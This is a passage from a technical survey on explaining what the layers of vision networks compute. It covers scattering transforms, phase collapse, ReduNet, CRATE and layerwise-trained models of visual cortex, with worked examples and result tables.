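$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\big(S_w\,S_b^{+}\big),$$

where $S_w$ measures variation within classes, $S_b$ measures variation between the class averages, and the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. With a single number per image, $D$ is simply the first divided by the second. If dogs average 3 and cats average 1, and the two are equally common, the averages vary around 2 with a variance of 1. If the variance within each class is 0.5, then $D = 0.5$. Lower values mean better separation.

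He and Su found that in fully trained networks

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

so each layer reduces $D$ by about the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818. The value halved about every three and a half layers, and after 19 layers only about 2% of it remained. The logarithm of $D$ fell in an almost perfect straight line, with correlations between −0.997 and −1 in nine such networks. AlexNet and VGG trained on small images followed the pattern a little less closely.

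In residual networks, the pattern holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. Experiments that delete layers also suggest that the useful unit of analysis is larger than a single layer.

The law describes the training images and appears only late in training. In the 20-layer network it began to emerge after about 100 passes through the data. Before that, the lower layers improved faster, and the upper ones caught up later. The law doesn't appear without batch normalisation, and it seems to fail for the language model BERT. He and Su report that a network that followed the law had better test accuracy than one that didn't (23.85% against 19.67%), despite similar training losses, but both accuracies were low.

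He and Su leave open why the law holds. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under certain conditions, that separation improves at least geometrically in networks without rectification. The proof uses a simpler measure than $D$: total variation within classes divided by total variation between them. A linear layer can reduce this ratio by shrinking the directions in which classes don't differ, so the result is consistent with He and Su's remark that linear operations leave $D$ roughly unchanged. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that a nonlinear layer can push the class averages apart or pull each class closer to its own average, depending on the nonlinearity.

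He and Su conclude that a few neurons in one layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, since every layer makes an equal and small contribution. This doesn't follow, because a layer's contribution could come mostly from a few units. In VGG-16, for example, removing 20 units from one layer reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing ski resorts to near chance. He and Su's call to consider all layers together is better supported, since the snow and mountain units in that layer depend on all the layers below.

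### Random draws and units with names

Guth and colleagues go further, arguing from their CIFAR-10 results that in large enough networks the information that matters lies in the covariances, not in individual units. This seems to contradict the evidence that units match concepts people can name.

Their Gaussian version makes a testable prediction. Suppose a layer's weights vary equally along two perpendicular directions, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges. A Gaussian draw is then equally likely to point anywhere in between, so only 22% of units would lie within 10 degrees of a pure detector of either kind. Theodosis gives an intuition for why training would produce a different result. Units start as random mixtures, but a mixture of a vertical and a horizontal edge detector hardly detects edges at all, so training pushes units to specialise.

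Units in ordinary convolutional networks do specialise, as AlexNet's first-layer filters and InceptionV1's curve detectors show. Guth and colleagues accept that a single Gaussian can't produce such filters, and cite studies of units with recognisable meanings in networks trained on ImageNet. Their scattering networks avoid the problem by fixing the oriented filters instead of learning them. The experiment therefore leaves out the part of the network where the evidence for specialised units is strongest.

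In Network Dissection's rotation test, random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the original units did. This is weaker evidence against the Gaussian model than it first appears, because the test mixed the units after rectification. The model implies that mixing the weighted sums before rectification would give equally good units.

The general form of the rainbow model doesn't require a Gaussian weight distribution, and it allows for nameable units. If 5% of a distribution lay close to curve detectors, a layer of 256 randomly drawn units would typically contain about 13 of them. In these terms, Olah and colleagues' universality claim is that different networks draw their units from similar distributions. Guth and colleagues suggest trying mixtures of several Gaussians next, which would allow for distinct families of units with random variation within each family. Researchers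 could draw a new network from such a mixture and run Network Dissection on it. If its units matched as many concepts as those of a trained network, the families would account for the nameable units, and the exact weights of any one unit would matter much less.

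## Layers derived from a stated principle

The rainbow model describes layers that training has already shaped. Another approach is to start from what a layer should do and derive its calculation from that. Some systems from before the deep learning era came close. Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980) alternated layers that detect a pattern with layers that respond if the pattern occurs anywhere in a small neighbourhood. HMAX, which Riesenhuber and Poggio published in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex, first applied fixed filters for edges at several angles and then kept the strongest response among neighbouring positions. Every layer had a stated purpose, either to detect something more complex or to tolerate shifts in position. But the designers borrowed these operations from the biology of the visual cortex rather than deriving them from a mathematical requirement.

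### The scattering transform

Mallat started from the requirement that a description of an image should hardly change when the image shifts or bends slightly, but should keep enough detail to tell different images apart. Blurring the image provides the stability but loses too much detail. The *scattering transform*, which Mallat introduced in 2012, meets both demands fairly well using fixed filters instead of learned ones.

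Its filters are *wavelets*, small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. Each wavelet has an angle and a scale, which sets the width of the stripes. Each wavelet consists of two filters, identical except that the stripes in one are shifted by a quarter of their spacing. At each position, the two filters produce two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which form the complex number $a + ib$. The size of this number, the *modulus* $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, measures how strongly the image is striped at that scale and angle. Its direction, the *phase*, gives the exact position of the stripes.

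Suppose the pair gives 3 and 4, so the modulus is 5. If the stripes in the image move by a quarter of their spacing, the pair gives −4 and 3, but the modulus is still 5. Taking the modulus therefore discards the exact position and keeps the strength.

The transform of an image $x$ works as follows.

1. Apply the wavelets at every scale $j_1$ and angle $\theta_1$, and take the modulus of each result.
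2. Average each map over neighbourhoods about $2^J$ pixels wide, where $J$ is the number of scales.
3. To recover some of the detail lost in averaging, go back to the maps from step 1, apply the wavelets again, take the modulus, and average those results too.

With $\psi$ for a wavelet, $\phi_J$ for the averaging filter and $\star$ for convolution, the three sets of outputs are

$$S_0 = x \star \phi_J, \qquad S_1 = |x \star \psi_{j_1,\theta_1}| \star \phi_J, \qquad S_2 = \big|\,|x \star \psi_{j_1,\theta_1}| \star \psi_{j_2,\theta_2}\big| \star \phi_J.$$

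The modulus has to come before the averaging. A wavelet's weights sum to zero, so averaging its raw output over a large enough area would give zero for every image.

Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, give the number of output channels for $L$ angles as

$$1 + JL + \tfrac12 J(J-1)L^2.$$

With 3 scales and 8 angles, the blurred image gives 1 channel and the first round of wavelets gives 24. The second round uses only coarser scales than the first, because other combinations carry almost no signal. That leaves 3 pairs of scales, each with 8 × 8 pairs of angles, or 192 channels. The total is 217 channels for each colour and 651 for all three. A third round would add little, so researchers usually leave it out.

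Each of these channels comes with a description of what it measures. For example, one of the 192 might measure how much the strength of fine vertical stripes varies from left to right at a coarser scale. Interpreting a second-layer unit in AlexNet, by contrast, requires looking for images that excite it.

### Why small shifts hardly matter

Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, prove a bound on the effect of a shift. Let $x_\tau$ be the image $x$ moved by $\tau$ pixels. If a wavelet has average frequency $\xi$ and responds to a band of frequencies of width $\sigma$ around it, then at every position

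$$\big|x_\tau \star \psi - e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}(x \star \psi)\big| \;\le\; \sigma\,|\tau|\,\lVert x\rVert.$$

The factor $e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}$ has modulus 1, so it changes only the phase. A small shift therefore mainly rotates the phase of a wavelet's output, and the output's modulus can change by no more than the right-hand side. Wavelets with wider stripes cover more of the image and respond to a narrower band of frequencies, so they tolerate longer shifts.

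A slight bend moves different parts of the image by different amounts. But within the small region that one wavelet covers, the bend is close to a simple shift, so the same reasoning applies. This is why the filters need to be local. The Fourier transform uses waves that span the whole image. Shifts leave its modulus unchanged, but small deformations can change it greatly.

### Where fixed filters stop being enough

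In *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014) ran an early test comparing scattering with the first layers of a network trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on each kind of output, using two collections of object photographs. Their second scattering layer also applied wavelets across neighbouring angles.

| Layers | Caltech-101: scattering | Caltech-101: trained network | Caltech-256: scattering | Caltech-256: trained network |
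|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 66.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 3 | not given | 72.3% | not given | 46.0% |
| 7 | not given | 85.5% | not given | 72.6% |

Two fixed scattering layers did about as well as the first two layers of a trained network, even though scattering used only greyscale images on Caltech-256. The comparison somewhat favours scattering, because the trained layers had been trained to feed five more layers rather than a linear classifier. Adding a third wavelet layer didn't reduce the errors. Oyallon and colleagues concluded that the first two layers deal with shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and that later layers have to learn their filters.

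ImageNet is harder for fixed filters alone. A linear classifier on scattering outputs classifies 27.0% of images correctly. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), adding a single learned stage raised such a classifier's accuracy from 26.1% to 51.6%. The stage rewrites the scattering output as a sparse combination of learned patterns, which discards nearly half the signal's energy as clutter.

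In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) fed the fixed network's 651 channels, at 28 × 28 positions, into a 10-layer ResNet, which they trained. The hybrid's top five predictions missed the correct category on 11.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 11.1% for an 18-layer ResNet that they trained the same way. The hybrid had 12.8 million learned weights and the 18-layer ResNet had 11.7 million, so the fixed layers reduced the number of layers that had to be learned but not the number of weights.

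Fixed filters help most when there is little training data. With 500 images from CIFAR-10, a hybrid reached 54.7% accuracy, while a comparable fully trained network reached 46.5%. With all 50,000, the best hybrid reached 93.1%, but one fully trained network reached 96.0%. The fixed filters tolerate shifts and deformations by design, so the network evidently doesn't have to learn this tolerance from examples, an advantage that matters less as the number of examples grows.

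### Reading the first learned layer

In another design, Oyallon and colleagues replaced the ResNet with three layers that mix channels but never combine neighbouring positions, followed by fully connected layers. Before those final layers, each output depended only on a patch about 16 pixels wide. The network matched AlexNet, with a top-1 error of 43.0% against 43.1%. A network therefore doesn't need layers that gradually combine larger and larger regions to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

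The first of the learned layers was unusually easy to study because each of its inputs had a known scale and angle. The researchers found that a unit's weights mostly vary slowly with the angle of the input wavelet, so its response changes little when the pattern in a patch turns slightly. They then expressed the weights as a sum of slow and fast variations over angle and set the smallest 80% of the terms to zero. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points without retraining.

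This explains one property of the layer mechanistically, without labelling any units. But it doesn't explain what any of the layer's 1,024 units detect, and the inputs to the next learned layer no longer have a known scale and angle.

### Learning how to mix the channels

Later versions keep the wavelets at every stage and learn only how to combine channels between stages. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat alternate between layers that separate the class averages and layers that concentrate each class around its average.

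Rectified wavelets separate textures by turning differences in the spread of their outputs into differences in the average. Suppose a wavelet's output follows a bell curve centered at zero for two textures, with a standard deviation of 1 for one texture and 3 for the other. A linear classifier can't separate the textures using their average outputs, since both are zero. After rectification, each average equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives about 0.4 and 1.2. The layer also includes a copy of each filter with its sign reversed. Because $\max(0,u) - \max(0,-u) = u$, a linear classifier can recover the original output by subtraction, so it can't do worse after this step than before.

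The other kind of layer applies *soft thresholding*, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount $\lambda$ and sets any value within $\lambda$ of zero to zero. If $\lambda = 1.5$, then 4 becomes 2.5 and −0.8 becomes 0. When a class average consists of a few large values and the variation around it consists of many small ones, soft thresholding removes much of the variation and moves the average only slightly. A formula sets the threshold, and training adjusts only the weights that mix channels.

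Zarka and colleagues checked whether the layers did their jobs. They measured the separation between class averages relative to the variation within classes at each layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. (A higher value is better here, unlike the measure in He and Su's law.)

| Layer | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | | separate | concentrate | separate | concentrate | separate | concentrate | separate | concentrate |
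| Ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

Every concentrating layer raised the ratio. The separating layers raised it a lot at the start, but the one at layer 3 lowered it and the one at layer 5 left it unchanged. Zarka and colleagues attribute this to the separating layers also reducing the number of channels, which can discard useful information. The concentrating layers in the measured network used a thresholded rectifier, which can also separate averages, so the two types of layer did not have entirely separate roles.

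### Removing the phase

Guth, Zarka and Mallat argue that the modulus does most of the work and that no thresholds are needed. In their network each layer mixes the channels with learned weights $P_j$, applies fixed wavelets $W$, and takes the modulus:

$$x_{j+1} = |W P_j x_j|.$$

A *phase collapse* removes the phase of a wavelet's complex output by keeping only its modulus. The argument for it concerns classes whose images can shift freely by a few pixels. If striped shirts appear at arbitrary positions, the phase of a wavelet's output is equally likely to take any value, so the complex outputs average to zero, as they do for every other class. Taking the modulus gives the classes different averages. Thresholding a complex number reduces its size but keeps its phase, so the averages remain zero.

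To test this, Guth and colleagues replaced the modulus with functions that keep the phase and trained each network on CIFAR-10. Some versions also had *skip connections*, which pass both the unmodified and the processed wavelet output to the next layer.

| Function after the wavelets | Error without skip connections | Error with skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 11.7% | 7.7% |
| Soft thresholding | 36.7% | 22.5% |
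| Three other functions that keep the phase | 38.5–40.7% | 17.0–19.5% |

Scattering without any learned mixing had an error of 27.7%. Networks that kept the phase and had no skip connections did worse, even though they could learn to mix their channels. The theory's explanation for why stacking thresholds achieves so little is that making a signal sparse tends to leave its phases random, and another change of axes can't make a signal with random phases much sparser. By numerical estimates, it could reduce the signal's total size by about a further 11%.

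The skip connections help because position sometimes matters. Sky usually appears at the top of a photograph, for example, and removing every phase would discard some of that information. With skip connections, the network has versions with and without phase, and the learned weights determine which it uses.

The ImageNet results show how much of the error each learned part removes. The ResNet-18 row uses a published result that differs slightly from the one Oyallon and colleagues got when they trained the network themselves.

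| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | 73.0% | 54.1% |
| Scattering with a 10-layer ResNet on top | 31.3% | 11.4% |
| Learned mixing at every scale | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| The same, with thresholded rectifiers | 29.7% | 10.7% |
| Phase collapse | 35.9% | 15.2% |
| Phase collapse with skip connections | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 10.9% |

Two networks built on different principles match ResNet-18's accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show which principle, if either, ResNet-18 follows. Guth and colleagues reply that earlier networks based on thresholding succeeded only because they also removed signs or phases, for instance with rectifiers.

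An ordinary network could compute a phase collapse too. For a wavelet $\psi$, let $\psi_\alpha$ be the real filter whose stripes are shifted by a phase $\alpha$. Then

$$|x \star \psi| = \frac12 \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max(0,\, x \star \psi_\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

A sum over four equally spaced phases approximates the integral, staying between 0.79 and 1.11 times the correct value. AlexNet's first layer contains groups of filters with nearly the same angle and stripe width but different phases, as this calculation would need. It has not yet been shown that AlexNet's later layers add up these filters' responses in this way. One could test this by checking whether the next layer gives similar positive weights to all the filters in such a group.

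Guth and Ménard's later experiments with redrawn weights used networks of this family. Zarka and colleagues call the properties of the learned mixing weights a major open mathematical question. The principle explains why a layer mixes channels before applying wavelets, but the table suggests that the particular mixture accounts for much of the accuracy.

### Turning an objective into a network

Scattering starts from a property that each layer's output should have, while another approach starts from a single number that measures the quality of the whole representation and designs each layer to increase it. Many optimisation algorithms repeat a simple step until the result stops improving. *Unrolling* turns such an algorithm into a deep network by writing out a fixed number of steps and treating each as a layer. Gregor and LeCun did this in 2010 for an algorithm that finds sparse codes.

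Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *ReduNet*, chose an objective based on data compression. Let each column of the table $Z$ hold the $n$ features of one of $m$ images. The *coding rate* estimates how many bits per image are needed to record the features with a typical error of at most $\epsilon$:

$$R(Z) = \frac12 \log_2\det\!\left(I + \frac{n}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

The rate is high when the features spread out in many directions. Let $R_c(Z)$ be the average rate when each class has its own code. The objective is to maximise the *rate reduction*

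$$\Delta R = R(Z) - R_c(Z),$$

so the features of all images together should spread out while those of each class stay compact. Features must have a fixed length, since otherwise one could raise the objective just by scaling them up.

Take two equally common classes, two features of total length 1, and $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$.

| Arrangement | $R$ | $R_c$ | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes lie along the same axis | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
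| Each class spreads over both axes | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Each class has its own axis | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.42 |

Only the last arrangement separates the classes, and only it has a positive score. Chan and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the best arrangement puts the classes in subspaces at right angles to one another, with each class using as many dimensions as it is allowed. Ordinary classification training tends instead to shrink each class's features towards a single point.

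### How ReduNet builds a layer

A ReduNet layer takes one step uphill on $\Delta R$. Differentiating the objective gives the matrices

$$E = \alpha\,(I + \alpha ZZ^{\mathsf T})^{-1}, \qquad C_j = \alpha_j\,(I + \alpha_j Z_jZ_j^{\mathsf T})^{-1},$$

where $Z_j$ holds the features of class $j$, and $\alpha$ and $\alpha_j$ are constants that depend on the number of images and the precision. The construction works as follows.

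1. Compute $E$ and every $C_j$ from the current features of the training images.
2. For each image, estimate the probability $\pi_j$ that it belongs to class $j$. This probability is high when $C_jz$ is small.
3. Move the image's features $z$ to

$$z + \eta\Big(Ez - \sum_j \gamma_j\,\pi_j\,C_jz\Big),$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the share of training images in class $j$ and $\eta$ is the step size, and rescale the result to length 1.

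4. Use the new features to build the next layer.

The term with $E$ pushes features along directions in which the whole collection varies little, which spreads the collection out. The terms with $C_j$ remove the part of an image's features that doesn't fit its likely class. Step 2 is necessary because new images come without labels. This step also makes the layer nonlinear.

When a shifted image should belong to the same class as the original, Chan and colleagues add every shifted copy to the training data. This turns $E$ and $C_j$ into convolutions that mix all channels, and the number of channels stays the same from layer to layer.

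A formula gives every weight in these layers, without backpropagation. The mechanistic and end-to-end explanations are therefore nearly the same. Anyone with the training images, initial filters and settings can calculate what each layer will do and state what each matrix is for.

### The price of exact weights

Chan and colleagues built a 30-layer ReduNet from 500 handwritten digits, using fixed random filters before the first layer. They also trained the same architecture by backpropagation, with an extra classification layer, and tested all versions on 10,000 new digits.

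| Starting weights | Backpropagation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Built by the formulas | No | 89.8% |
| Random | Yes | 93.2% |
| Built by the formulas | Yes | 97.8% |

The built network learned from far fewer images than the others, which used the whole training set, so backpropagation alone doesn't explain the 8-point gap. The comparison between the two trained versions is fairer, and it shows that the formulas clearly provide a better start than random weights. But once backpropagation has changed the weights, $E$ and $C_j$ no longer follow from the formulas, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that they still spread the collection out or compress the classes.

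Chan and colleagues say that ReduNet should work when each class is already close to a linear subspace, which is not true of most photographs. When the basic step converges slowly, the networks they describe have hundreds of layers. Their results therefore demonstrate the method but do not show that it could replace a ResNet.

Maximising rate reduction also works as the training objective for an ordinary network. Chan and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the usual loss. When half of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 84.3% with rate reduction and 60.3% with the usual loss. They point out that the final features of this ResNet are easier to interpret, but the network that produces them is not. Because the objective is stated only for the output, it does not explain what the middle layers do.

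### Attention as a compression step

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, apply the same idea to vision transformers. Their network, CRATE, works on the patches of an image, and each column of $Z$ now describes one patch. Instead of one subspace for each class, the network has $K$ learned subspaces, with directions $U_1, \dots, U_K$, that patches of any class can use. The objective is to maximise

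$$R(Z) - R_c(Z;\, U_1,\dots,U_K) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. Patches should spread out overall, lie close to the subspaces, and use few features each.

Each layer has two parts. The first compresses the patches by taking a step that lowers $R_c$. Yu and colleagues motivate its form with a simplified case, in which a single patch $z$ is a point from one of the subspaces plus random noise of size $\sigma$. The best estimate of the original point is approximately

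$$z' = \sum_k w_k\,U_kU_k^{\mathsf T}z, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\lVert U_1^{\mathsf T}z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},\dots,\frac{\lVert U_K^{\mathsf T}z\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This projects the patch onto every subspace and gives the most weight to the subspaces that fit it best. Suppose the subspaces are the two axes of a plane, $\sigma = 1$, and $z = (2, 1)$. The weights are about 0.82 and 0.18, so $z'$ is about $(1.64, 0.18)$. The ratio of the first coordinate to the second rises from 2 to about 9.

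The formula resembles attention with one head for each subspace. An ordinary attention head uses separate learned matrices to compare patches and to extract the information it passes on, whereas here a single projection $U_k^{\mathsf T}z$ does both. With many patches, Yu and colleagues derive the attention step by lowering the coding rate of the whole set, so each patch's update also depends on the other patches.

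The second part makes the result sparse and takes the place of the transformer's MLP block. It uses a learned dictionary $D$ and performs one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm, starting from the compressed patch $z$:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \max\!\big(0,\; z + \eta D^{\mathsf T}(z - Dz) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

The term with $D^{\mathsf T}$ improves the reconstruction, and subtracting $\eta\lambda$ switches weak features off. A sparse autoencoder balances reconstruction and sparsity in the same way, but researchers add it to a network after training, whereas CRATE does this balancing as part of its own computation.

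Yu and colleagues report that trained CRATE networks compress and sparsify their representations of ImageNet photographs, and that their accuracy is very close to that of a standard vision transformer. A later, scaled-up version reached 85.1% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset. Derived architectures can therefore reach accuracy well above that of ResNet-18.

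### Whether CRATE's layers are explained

Yu and colleagues call CRATE fully mathematically interpretable, although they train its subspaces and dictionaries end to end by backpropagation. They address this apparent conflict by distinguishing the forward pass from training. In the forward pass, each layer takes a step that improves the objective. Training only fits the subspaces and dictionaries to the data that each layer receives. On this view, a layer's mathematical role is known even though its weights are learned.

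The classification loss measures only how well the network predicts labels, not how well the subspaces fit the data. A subspace that describes the patches badly but helps to distinguish two breeds of dog would lower the loss, so training would keep it. The derivation also uses approximations, and even an exact step improves an objective only if the step is small enough. Researchers therefore need to measure, in each network, whether a trained layer does what it was derived to do, as Yu and colleagues did.

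The measurements need careful interpretation because each layer learns its own subspaces. A layer may bring patches closer to its own subspaces and still leave them far from the next layer's, so the layers don't simply step towards one fixed goal. Steady improvement with depth also isn't unique to derived networks, since He and Su's law describes it in ordinary networks. An informative test would compare the trained CRATE network with a standard transformer of the same size and with a CRATE network with random weights. If either compressed its patches as well as the trained CRATE network, the measurements would be little help in showing what the derivation adds.

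A more demanding test, drawing on ReduNet, would replace the learned subspaces in each layer of a trained CRATE network with subspaces computed to best fit the patches arriving at that layer. If accuracy stayed about the same, the weights would follow from the data and the objective, as the explanation implies. If accuracy fell sharply, the learned subspaces must contain something the objective doesn't account for.

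A layer that passed this test would still need further study. The derivation specifies that every attention head compresses patches towards a subspace, but not what that subspace represents. One head might respond to fur and another to the edges of wheels, and researchers would have to find this out from images and interventions, as they do in any other transformer.

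## Training each stage on its own objective

CRATE's derivation gives each layer a role, but its weights are trained on a single error measured at the output. In *layerwise training*, each layer or stage has its own loss, and no error signal passes between stages. A second-stage unit's weights therefore depend only on the second stage's objective and the input it receives from the first stage, so the objective might explain what the stage does. The layers can be ordinary convolutions.

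### The underconstraint argument

Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, argue that end-to-end training doesn't constrain the middle layers enough. Their evidence comes from Brain-Score, a platform that compares networks with recordings from the visual cortex, where signals pass through a series of areas from V1 and V2 to V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Networks on the platform with higher ImageNet accuracy were also closer to human recognition behaviour (a correlation of 0.57) and, to a lesser extent, to neurons in IT. But higher accuracy didn't predict a better match to neurons in V1 and V2, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

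Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that this is because a large network can reach the same final error with many different sets of early features, including shortcuts that work on the training images but generalise badly. The labels constrain the last layers directly, but the first layers only through the layers in between. The best earlier models of V1 and V2 came from adversarial training, which adds the constraint that tiny changes to the pixels shouldn't change the answer.

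The missing correlation fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Training could constrain a layer tightly and still make it unlike the cortex, perhaps because V1 serves many purposes besides naming objects. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in several networks trained end to end, which suggests that such training constrains some early features. A more direct test would be to train the same network many times from different random weights and see whether its early layers vary less when each stage has its own objective.

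### An objective matched to each stage

The simplest approach is to train every stage on an objective that works for a whole network. Parthasarathy and colleagues think such an objective is too hard for the early stages. A first-layer unit in AlexNet covers a patch 11 pixels wide, so it can't learn to recognise an object across large changes of viewpoint. They therefore made the task easier for the first stage than for the second. Their model, LCL-V2, consists of the first two convolutional stages of AlexNet, which represent the visual areas V1 and V2. It learns from ImageNet photographs without labels.

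1. Cut a patch from the centre of each photograph, 56 pixels wide for the first stage and 112 for the second.
2. Make two versions of the patch by cropping it at random, varying the brightness and contrast, and adding noise to one of them. For the first stage, each crop keeps 60% to 90% of the patch's area. For the second, it keeps 30% to 90%.
3. Pass both versions through the stage and then through a small auxiliary network, which produces 2,048 numbers for each version.
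4. Over a batch of photographs, compute the correlation $r_{mn}$ between number $m$ for the first version and number $n$ for the second.
5. Adjust the stage and its auxiliary network to reduce

$$L = \sum_m (r_{mm} - 1)^2 + \lambda \sum_{m \neq n} r_{mn}^2.$$

This is the *Barlow Twins* loss, which Zbontar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for training whole networks. The first term rewards numbers that stay the same when the patch changes slightly. The second penalises numbers that duplicate one another, since otherwise all 2,048 could measure the same thing. For example, suppose there are only two numbers, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 for the matching pairs and 0.3 for each of the two non-matching pairs. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.068$.

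The patch width and the range of crop sizes double from the first stage to the second, matching the rough doubling of receptive field size between V1 and V2. Patches for the second stage pass through the first stage, but the second stage's loss changes only that stage's weights.

Each stage now has a clear purpose, which is to describe patches of a certain size without redundancy and in a way that is stable under deformations of a certain strength. Mallat derived the scattering transform from a similar requirement. This purpose describes the stage as a whole, but no single unit has to be meaningful, because the loss applies to the output of the auxiliary network, which can combine units freely.

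### Predicting neurons in V2

The recordings came from 103 V2 neurons in macaques that viewed 450 images. Half the images were textures from 15 families, and half were noise with the same amount of fine and coarse detail as the textures. Parthasarathy and colleagues used linear regression to predict each neuron's response from a network's activity. They scored each network by the share of predictable variation it explained in the median neuron.

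| Network | Training | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| LCL-V2 | Separate objective for each stage | 41.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels, adversarial | 40.2% |
| AlexNet | Labels, adversarial | 39.7% |
| AlexNet | Labels | 35.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 32.0% |

LCL-V2 was the best model of these neurons on Brain-Score in June 2024, but its lead over the adversarially trained AlexNet was small. It predicted about 60% of the neurons better than that network did and the rest worse.

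A second test concerned a known property of V2. Neurons there tend to respond more to a texture than to the matching noise, whereas V1 neurons don't. If $t$ and $n$ are a neuron's average responses to a texture family and to its noise, the strength of this preference is

$$R = \frac{t - n}{t + n}.$$

A neuron that fires 12 times for the texture and 8 times for the noise scores 0.2. Parthasarathy and colleagues ranked the 15 families by their average score in the real neurons and in each model. The ranking from LCL-V2 had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from the neurons, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained AlexNet and 0.58 for the supervised one. With only 15 families, these differences are barely significant (p = 0.040 and 0.047), but they are larger than the differences in overall fit.

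Layerwise training produces these gains only when each stage has an objective of the right difficulty. An earlier layerwise method used the same loss but gave every stage the large images and strong deformations meant for a whole network, and it predicted V2 worse than standard end-to-end training did. Parthasarathy and colleagues' own model also fit V2 less well when they changed the patch size or the deformation in the second stage. They have only a rough rule for choosing each stage's objective, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to apply to residual networks or transformers, where skip connections and attention make it unclear how much a given layer can compute.

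### Making the same mistakes as people

To test recognition, Parthasarathy and colleagues froze the two stages and trained the rest of AlexNet on top of them with ImageNet labels. They compared this network's answers with people's on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. *Error consistency* measures whether two observers get the same images right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would produce:

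$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the two observers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right half the time would agree on 50% of images by chance. If they agree on 60%, the score is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$.

| Network (all AlexNet) | ImageNet | Altered images | Error consistency with people |
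|---|---|---|---|
| Two layerwise stages, rest trained on labels | 52.7% | 49.2% | 0.211 |
| Labels, end to end | 59.0% | 44.3% | 0.165 |
| Labels, adversarial | 39.9% | 39.1% | 0.176 |
| Barlow Twins, end to end | 45.9% | 45.1% | 0.166 |

The layerwise stages lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on ordinary photographs and raised it by about 5 on altered ones. Two people score 0.43 when their mistakes are compared, so even the best of these networks makes mostly different mistakes from a person.

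### Three stages that learn from one video

LCL-V2's two stages learn from different images, but every area of a brain has to learn from whatever the eyes are looking at. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) add a third stage, which stands for V4, and train all three stages on the same eight-frame videos. Each video moves and zooms smoothly between two crops of an ImageNet photograph.

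The difficulty of the task now depends on how much of the video each loss covers. At every stage, the loss averages activity over the central 7×7 positions of the feature map. Each stage halves the map's resolution, so these positions cover a region about twice as wide as at the previous stage. The loss also covers two frames at the first stage, four at the second and all eight at the third.

Suppose that a stage and its auxiliary network turn frame $t$ of video $b$ into a list of numbers $z_{b,t}$, scaled to length 1. The average over $T$ frames is

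$$c_b = \frac1T\sum_t z_{b,t},$$

and the loss is $L = -\lVert C\rVert_*$, where the columns of $C$ are the averages for a batch of videos. The *nuclear norm* $\lVert C\rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values. It is large when the columns are long and point in different directions. Two videos are enough to show how it works.

| Activity across the frames | Averages of the two videos | Nuclear norm |
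|---|---|---|
| Steady | At right angles, length 1 | 2 |
| Steady | Identical, length 1 | 1.41 |
| Changes from frame to frame | At right angles, length 0.5 | 1 |

A stage scores best when its output changes little during a video but differs greatly between videos. Yerxa and colleagues derive this score from *manifold capacity*, the number of groups of responses that a linear classifier could separate in a layer. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions about the shape of the groups.

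The network predicted neurons better than a supervised AlexNet in all three areas and about as well as an adversarially trained one. Handmade filters for edges at several angles and scales predicted V1 better than any trained network. Training on labels improved the fit to V1 only modestly over random weights, which supports the claim that labels do little to make early layers resemble V1.

### What blocking the gradients contributes

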